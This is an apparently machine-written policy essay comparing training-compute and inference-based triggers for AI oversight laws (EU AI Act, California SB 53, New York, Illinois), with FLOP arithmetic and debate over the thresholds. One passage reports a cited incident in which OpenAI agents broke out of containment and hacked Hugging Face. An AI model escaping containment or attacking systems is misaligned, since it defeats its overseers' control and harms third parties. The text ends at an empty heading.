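# Inference volume versus training compute as a trigger for AI oversight obligations

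## How AI laws decide whom they cover

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence cover only a few companies, so each law needs a test to identify them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all chosen roughly the same test, which places extra duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model passes a fixed threshold. Training happens before release, so the test takes no account of how many people go on to use the model or how much work it does for them.

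A law could measure how much a company's models are used, either instead of training compute or alongside it. It might cover a company once its models serve a certain number of people, process a certain amount of text, or power a certain number of AI agents (systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human input at each step). Such a threshold would be a trigger, the test that decides whether an oversight obligation applies. What the obligation requires is a separate choice. Legislators can pair a low trigger with a light duty, such as notifying a regulator, and reserve yearly outside audits for companies that pass a higher one.

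### Training, inference and how to count them

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. During training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce outputs. Examples include a chatbot answering a question and an agent rewriting a company's software overnight. A developer pays for a training run once, while inference costs money every time someone uses the model.

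Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, so both can be measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single basic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, but the laws use FLOP as a count. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model.

Two approximations cover most of the estimates in this field. To process one token, a model uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so inference costs about 2 × P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters. Training needs this forward pass too, and then a backward pass that works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and for a training set of D tokens:

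training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, give developers this formula for estimating their own compute totals, but only for some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For those models, P has to be the number of active parameters, or the formula overstates the computation several times over.

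Both formulas also omit the computation needed to relate each token to the text before it. This computation is small for short texts but grows with length, so 2 × P is too low for an agent that works with hundreds of pages in its context. The formula can also be too high, because a provider can store its results for text the model has already read, and those tokens then require far less computation. The training formula, 6 × P × D, describes one pass over an existing body of text, but developers also generate text to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever scored well. Generating these attempts is inference, and the training formula omits them unless the developer adds them separately.

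The Commission's second method estimates compute from the hardware used rather than the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission lets developers use either method, or another, provided that in their best judgment the result is accurate to within 30%.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. On Nvidia H100 chips, at the speed and 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in one of its examples, that is about 5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour), or three weeks on 10,000 chips.

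This model uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token of inference, so its inference compute equals its training compute after 45 trillion tokens, three times the number in the training data. The ratio is the same for a model of any size, because training takes 6 × P × D FLOP and inference takes 2 × P FLOP per token, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Dividing the first by the second cancels P and gives 3 × D tokens.

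How soon inference compute overtakes training compute depends on how much customers use the model. Suppose 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, counting both input and output. That is a trillion tokens a day, and inference overtakes training in 45 days. If those people hand their work to agents that use ten times as many tokens, it takes four and a half days. Even at the lighter rate, the model's aggregate inference, meaning its total over a year, is 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight times the training compute. None of the compute thresholds now in law counts any of this inference.

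### The European presumption

The AI Act sets duties at two levels. The first covers "general-purpose" models, meaning those able to do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of such models must provide some documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", for which the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

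That threshold is only a presumption. The Act targets models with capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and it presumes that any model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer may contest this when it notifies the Commission, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can cite poor benchmark results, for example, but not its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to manage. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria that include the number of users.

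The obligation to notify can apply before the model exists. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission expects an estimate of training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep a running total of compute for as long as it develops the model.

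The Commission's general rule is that this total includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Some of that computation is itself inference, which matters when comparing training compute with inference volume. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten counts the inference used for all 100. The developer may leave out testing, exploratory research, and the training of any larger model whose outputs the new model learns from.

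So European law already counts some inference. The model in the example above sits 10% under the line, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer had used another model of the same size to write part of the training text. A little over 5 trillion tokens of such writing would carry the total past 10^25 and start the duties. Had the same model written the same 5 trillion tokens for paying customers, they would have added nothing. (The example is close enough to the line for the permitted error to matter too. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could belong to a model whose true figure is 1.1 × 10^25.)

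### The state laws

The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same number as a provisional threshold for reporting to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The higher threshold excludes many models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had reached 10^26.

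California came first, with Senate Bill 53. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further obligations. Unlike the EU's presumption, the 10^26 threshold is strict. A developer above it has no procedure for arguing that it should be exempt, and no official can designate a developer below it.

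New York and Illinois copied both of California's thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which goes beyond the other two laws by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

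Only two of the four laws were in force in December 2026. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Revenue test | Duties that follow |
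|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2, 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year, for the upper tier | All frontier developers: a transparency report with each new model; safety incidents reported within 15 days. Large ones: a published safety framework; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
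| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large ones also file a disclosure statement every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | As in New York, but with a yearly disclosure statement. From 2028, large ones publish the framework and undergo an annual outside audit |

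The revenue test is the closest the state laws come to measuring use, since a company whose models are popular will usually earn more. It is a loose measure because it counts all of the corporate group's revenue from the previous year, even revenue unrelated to AI. High revenue adds duties, including the framework and, in Illinois, the audit, but only for a developer that has already passed 10^26. A company below that compute threshold is not covered, however much it earns.

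Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that, under New York's law, companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A cloud company could serve most of the world's tokens, or a start-up could run a million agents, with other developers' models without having to report to the state under this law.

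The three state laws do address use in the duties they place on the developers they cover. All three require a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, meaning the company's running of its own models, whether or not it has released them. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". The developer must send a state agency summaries of any assessment of the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Legislators evidently thought that a model running inside a company could be dangerous, but they did not make the amount of use part of the test for who has these duties.

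### Joining one test to another

A law could add an activity test to its compute threshold instead of replacing the threshold. Whether a model must meet both tests or only one would then matter as much as where the threshold is set. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried both approaches. In May 2024 the bill covered models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, *or* on enough computation to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained on that much. As training methods improved, smaller and smaller runs would have met the second test, so the law would have covered more models. The final version covered models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP *and* at a cost above $100 million. As computing got cheaper, more and more models above the compute threshold would have fallen below the cost threshold, and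 the law would no longer have covered them.

Anyone drafting an activity trigger would face the same choice. Joining it to a training-compute threshold with "or" would add heavily used models that took little compute to train, while joining it with "and" would exempt developers whose large models hardly anyone runs. Someone who favors "taking use into account" could mean either of these nearly opposite policies.

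Congress may settle part of this before the states do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyzes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of 2026, that keeps the 10^26 threshold but would also require even an ordinary frontier developer to have more than $50 million in revenue. For three years, the draft would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate what happens after deployment, including use. That ban might or might not apply to a state law that imposed duties on developers but selected them by how much people used their models. A separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

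In the meantime, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or add other indicators to it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update SB 53's definitions. The statute directs the department to consider whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them, and to prefer definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. Developers can predict training compute fairly well because they have to budget for a large run before starting it. Use is harder to predict because they cannot know before release how popular a model will be.

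## The case for keeping training compute as the main trigger

Predictability is one part of a longer argument for keeping the compute thresholds, which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They concluded that training compute was the best measure available for picking out the few general-purpose models under development that deserve a closer look from regulators. They also called it a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

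### Why compute suits a first filter

The argument begins with scaling laws, the statistical relationships between the compute spent on a training run and the resulting model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. More compute lowers the loss by a fairly predictable amount, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler connect capability to risk in two ways. First, a model that is good at hacking can help a criminal, or cause harm on its own if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Second, people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures can do more harm.

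In the argument about reliance, training compute serves as a rough forecast of use, which an activity trigger would measure directly. That forecast can easily be wrong. A small model needs fewer operations per token, so a provider can sell its output at a low price, and a developer's most heavily used model may not be its largest.

The link between compute and loss is the best documented part of the chain, but it covers only part of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss in pretraining, the large first run, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe that run and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. European and Californian law also count the later stages,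 which looks wiser now that developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

Compute is also easy to count, and the rapid growth of training runs makes the exact counting method less important. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the 30% error that the European Commission allows equals about ten weeks of growth, and the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about twenty months.

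Training compute can also be counted earlier than most of the alternatives can be measured. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and users can't be counted until people are using it. Heim and Koessler reject both as first filters, although they think capability tests track danger better than compute does.

Training compute also suits a statute because the figure is available early. Under the performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, a developer near the threshold would have had to predict how well its model would perform, and perhaps argue about which benchmarks counted. Counting operations avoids that argument, and a court can check the arithmetic.

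Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can verify a developer's compute count without learning its secrets. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and multiplying those figures by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the computation. Ten thousand H100 chips can do at most about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in three weeks in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so their rental records would rule out a run of 10^26. But outsiders could not tell from the records whether the chips were used to train a model or to serve customers, and a developer that owns its chips has no rental records to check.

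Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold should keep the burden off small developers. On H100s at the speed assumed in the earlier example, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million GPU-hours, and 10^26 take ten times as many. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final run costs about $11 million at the lower threshold and $110 million at the higher one, excluding failed experiments and salaries. A well-funded start-up could afford $11 million, but few companies would spend $110 million on a single run.

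Finally, Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a hard measure to cheat. For a given architecture and training algorithm, they argue, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. Developers keep improving both architectures and algorithms, which Heim and Koessler regard as gradual technical progress rather than evasion. A regulator may not care about the difference, because either way a strong model falls below the threshold. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is hard to classify as either progress or evasion, since the Commission leaves the larger model's training out of the total.

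### What crossing the line should decide

Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a training compute threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and make the developer invest in understanding its risks, but should not, in general, determine which safeguards the developer must ultimately adopt.

Suppose two models each take 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Tests show that one is poor at biology and hacking and the other is very good at both. On Heim and Koessler's view, both developers should notify the regulator and run the tests, but only the test results can justify requiring one of them to restrict access to its model. A law may impose precautions at the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler judged that the AI Act and President Biden's executive order mostly used compute in this way.

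This limit makes compute much easier to defend as a trigger. Wrongly including a harmless model means some unnecessary paperwork and testing for its developer, whereas wrongly excluding a dangerous one may leave the regulator unaware that it exists. That difference favors a low threshold when the duties are light, but the argument weakens as legislators attach more burdensome duties, such as Illinois's yearly audits, to the same threshold.

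Heim and Koessler also suggest combining training compute with the number of users, so that a regulator catches the most widely used models as well as the most capable. They object that a user count cannot serve as the first filter before deployment, but this objection does not apply to using it as an additional filter afterwards.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized compute thresholds in the same year. In Heim and Koessler's summary, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that any threshold based on it may quickly become obsolete. A threshold written into law stays the same while the relationship between training compute and risk changes.

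Heim and Koessler concede much of this objection. They accept that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger, that some trained with little could be dangerous, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, an improved model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26, could match an unimproved one trained with twice the threshold. Counting fine-tuning compute would hardly help, since fine-tuning that used 1% of the original training compute would add only 10^23 FLOP.

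They reply that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. A first filter only has to work better than the other measures a regulator could use at the same moment, even if it doesn't predict risk well. Direct estimates of risk, capability tests and "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would be better proxies, but they are all much harder to measure.

That seems right as an answer to anyone who wants to abolish compute thresholds without replacing them. It is less useful to a legislator deciding whether compute is enough, because the best single filter can still miss a lot and a law can use more than one. The strength of the reply also depends on the date. Heim and Koessler themselves say that other metrics become more important as scaling laws break down and compute becomes a worse guide to risk. One sign of that would be a model at the frontier of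 capability trained with less compute than the threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on December 4, 2026, that outsiders overestimate how much compute Claude takes. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese report on his statement, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some models that had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to accelerate as AI does more of the research. The 10^26 FLOP figure covers reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

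A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss models that matter. We don't know how many it misses across the industry, because most developers keep their compute figures secret and Anthropic may not be typical. McCandlish thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations, and that several versions of the smaller Opus took less. If he is right, California's law covers Anthropic because of its largest models. But the law requires transparency reports only for models that individually exceed the threshold, so Anthropic could release a strong Opus model without one.

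Nesov's correction shows how little even a careful outsider can see. He had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the early versions of Opus 4, three times the Californian threshold. He assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that lets chips work faster. After McCandlish's statement, he supposed half as many chips and 16-bit arithmetic, at which the older chips run about half as fast. Together these changes cut his estimate to a quarter, about 7.5 × 10^25, which means the model was probably below the threshold.

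The number format is also a problem for the count itself, because a plain total of operations treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike. Nesov puts the difference in speed between them at 4.4 times on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, so the same chips running for the same time could produce totals more than four times apart.

As a practical example of the danger, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the law. The evidence for this is weaker. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that after OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the site, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state could have meant the compute threshold or the level of harm that makes an incident reportable. If it meant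 the level of harm, a lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable.

Anthropic had already proposed a lower threshold. When it supported SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and a capability threshold might follow as dangerous models become cheaper to train. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it would bring more versions of Claude under the rules.

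The proposal became a political fight in October, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the June ideas into legislative language. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

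EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, arguing that compliance costs would burden small developers more than rich laboratories and could give the laboratories an advantage. He also put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Michelle Lopes Maldonado shares the general concern in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), warning that too broad a definition would subject relatively benign models to needless regulation.

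The hundredfold gap is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement four days later. If an Opus model took 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, then a model that was recently among the strongest on sale used less than eight times 10^25 FLOP. Sacks may still be right about the very largest models.

Whether small firms would have to pay depends on the financial test. The table applies three rules to some invented developers.

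| Developer and its largest training run | California: 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^25 FLOP alone | Anthropic's June proposal: 10^25 FLOP and a financial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, 3 × 10^26 | Covered, upper tier | Covered | Covered |
| Large company, 7 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending, 2 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered | Missed |
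| Laboratory with no revenue and $600 million in research spending, 2 × 10^26 | Covered, lower tier | Covered | Missed |
| Laboratory with no revenue and $2 billion in research spending, 2 × 10^26 | Covered, lower tier | Covered | Covered |
| Large company whose model serves 100 million people a day, 8 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Sacks's complaint fits a rule based on 10^25 alone much better than it fits the June proposal, which would exempt the start-up. Even the compute-only rule would not have reached most of Silicon Valley in the recent past, since Epoch AI counted 12 developers worldwide at or above 10^25 as of June 2025. But his word "eventually" is fair, because more companies will be able to afford such a training run as chips get cheaper, and some of them will meet the financial test as the market grows.

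The laboratory spending $600 million raises the opposite worry. It has trained a model well above California's threshold and has duties there today, but the June proposal would leave it out. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. If the bill also keeps both parts of the June test, this laboratory would have no frontier AI duties under state or federal law.

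None of the three rules covers the popular model in the last row. In Europe, the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its number of users. In the United States, a threshold of 10^26 or 10^25 would not cover it, and one low enough to include it would also bring in a great many models that hardly anyone uses.

Heim and Koessler foresaw reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous models come to need less compute, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because smaller companies begin to cross it. Both are happening at once, so McCandlish can consider a threshold too high while Sacks considers the same one too low. Anthropic's answer is to use compute to decide which models are covered and a financial measure to decide which companies are.

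Lowering the threshold would also help only for a limited time. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods developed in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP. Another threefold gain would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25, below California's threshold, and two more would reduce it to below 10^25. A developer could then train a model as capable as Fable 5 without crossing any compute threshold now in law or in Anthropic's proposal.

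## The case for counting inference towards a model's capability

Developers can get a stronger model from less training compute by improving training methods or by having an existing model use more inference on each problem. This per-task inference can raise performance without adding to the training total. If it raises performance enough, a model well below a compute threshold can do what legislators expected only from models above it.

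The argument in this section concerns how much inference a model uses per task. This can be high when total inference is low, and vice versa. A chatbot that answers a billion simple questions uses a great deal of inference in total but very little on each question.

### How extra inference improves an answer

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads when choosing the next one, so a model that writes out its intermediate steps can build on them, notice a mistake and try another approach. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to do this at length. A post that Epoch AI published with policy writers at Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50%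 to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from that of the longer answers it made possible.

A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

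1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 500 give 99%. The extra attempts help only someone who can recognize a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests.

Without such a check, a user can take the most common answer, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows why voting stops helping. On a question with two possible answers, more votes make the wrong answer increasingly certain to win if the model is right less than half the time. The paper's framework also allows for problems where p, the chance that an attempt is correct, is zero, so even a perfect checker would find no correct answer.

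Developers can combine these methods in one program. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a pipeline for a set of visual puzzles in which several model calls explore a puzzle in parallel. Further calls turn the findings into a proposed solution, and ordinary code runs it and checks it against the puzzle's solved examples. Adding exploration calls improved performance, while extra samples at the later stage appeared to help less and less. The same number of tokens can therefore produce different levels of performance, depending on how the program uses them.

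### What larger budgets bought

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how inference compute affects evaluation results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. They raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens per question to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, and from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics. Each model made five runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version, the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it received only an acknowledgment.

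The larger budgets substantially improved results on both tests, on a benchmark of command-line work, and on hacking tasks for which the team reused earlier data. Results on some other benchmarks improved less. Newer models usually did better than older ones at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test at a small fixed budget may therefore understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones.

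The version with feedback is generous because people can't always check an answer at once, as programmers often can. A doctor, for example, has no answer key. Still, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions materially improved performance on every benchmark in the main experiment.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports how gains change as budgets grow from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, across four agent systems and four benchmarks. It measures improvement in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, and uses repeated independent attempts as the baseline. Suppose one side has ten attempts and the other has one, all of the same quality. The best of the eleven is ten times as likely to belong to the first side, and odds of ten to one are worth 400 Elo points. Each tenfold increase in the budget for independent attempts therefore adds 400 points, as long as someone can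 pick out the best attempt.

At smaller budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, since they could use what they had learned earlier in the session. That advantage disappeared at larger budgets. Results kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but past a certain point, starting again would work at least as well as letting the agent continue.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on tasks in four domains over increasingly long conversations. Accuracy generally rose at first and then leveled off or fell, and for some agents it fell from the start. The accumulated history interfered with the agents' reasoning, so they failed tasks that they had solved in shorter conversations.

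The setup may explain part of the difference. McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier part of a conversation with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. If better software around a model can delay its plateau, the plateau a developer measures at release may not hold a year later.

### Ord's argument about deployment

Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has examined what this means for compute thresholds in two versions of the same report. In the earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warned that extra inference "threatens to break this entire approach". In the October 2025 revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) wrote more mildly that it "complicates" the use of thresholds. Both versions distinguish between extra inference that developers use to answer users after release and extra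 inference they use to produce the next model.

For inference at deployment, the first version offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times the inference is worth about five times the pretraining compute, since 10^0.7 is about 5. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. He suggests that with 10,000 times the usual inference, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The rule gives 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so he has rounded up a little.

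Few people would pay 10,000 times the normal price for everyday questions. Ord expects the problem to appear first where someone spends that much on a small number of important tasks. He also points out that if each task needs 100 times the inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so a model that depends on extra inference has less immediate effect on the world than one with the same ability built in by training.

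The revised report doesn't recommend abandoning thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, and Ord thinks the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute. A threshold can therefore still pick out the strongest models, but it no longer guarantees that every model below it is weak.

Ord argued in the first version that adding deployment inference to the threshold would face serious problems. Present thresholds are meant to separate models that could be dangerous from those that can't. In his terms, they regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included deployment inference would regulate dangerous uses of objects.

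Training compute is fixed by the time a model is released, but each user decides afterwards how much inference to run. One user asks a single question, while another writes a program that calls the same model 10,000 times and keeps the best result. The model would be below the threshold for the first user and above it for the second. Limiting the length of each answer wouldn't solve this, because users can make more calls. If the developer has published the model's parameters, users can also run it on their own machines without any limit.

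As Ord notes, the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to allow for per-task inference compute when they assess risks. But this applies only to models the law already covers, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally fall below the threshold and avoid the assessment too.

### How far extra inference can go

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is a reply to Ord's argument from August 2026. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow in a program run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. MIRI's technical governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10^22. Ord's argument matters for such a ban because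 extra inference might give a permitted model just below the 10^24 limit the abilities that the ban was meant to prevent.

Ruiloba Portilla collected public results on four benchmarks, grouped them by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens and then flattened, among models from every half-year he examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, a factor of 25. (His own token counts give a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.)

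This is almost exactly Ord's estimate. If one order of magnitude of inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, then matching one order of magnitude of training takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude of inference. At that rate, raising a 10^24 model to the level of a 10^27 model would take about 16,000 times the inference, not far from Ord's 10,000. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about whether a model can make use of that much inference. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the gains run out first, in which case training compute would limit what inference can achieve.

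An older estimate, from Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, falls between them. They put the usual limit on gains at 100 to 1,000 times the normal level of inference, which reduces the training compute needed by about a factor of 100. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that gains continue until inference reaches 100,000 to a million times the normal level, which reduces training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On these figures, Ord's example would work for mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, but not for most other tasks.

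Ruiloba Portilla's evidence that scores reach a ceiling is weaker than his evidence for the price. His curves join results from different models, so a curve may flatten partly because some weak models write very long answers. He measured single benchmark runs and says repeated sampling, one of the main ways to use a very large budget, needs separate study. He also found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time.

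He probably overstates the computation needed for extra inference by measuring it in tokens instead of FLOP. If a developer increases a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times the parameters. Each token from the smaller model then takes about a third as much computation, so generating 14 times as many tokens takes only about 4.5 times as much.

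The trade between inference and training compute also varies widely by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. A single exchange rate written into law would be too high or too low for most tasks.

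### Inference inside training

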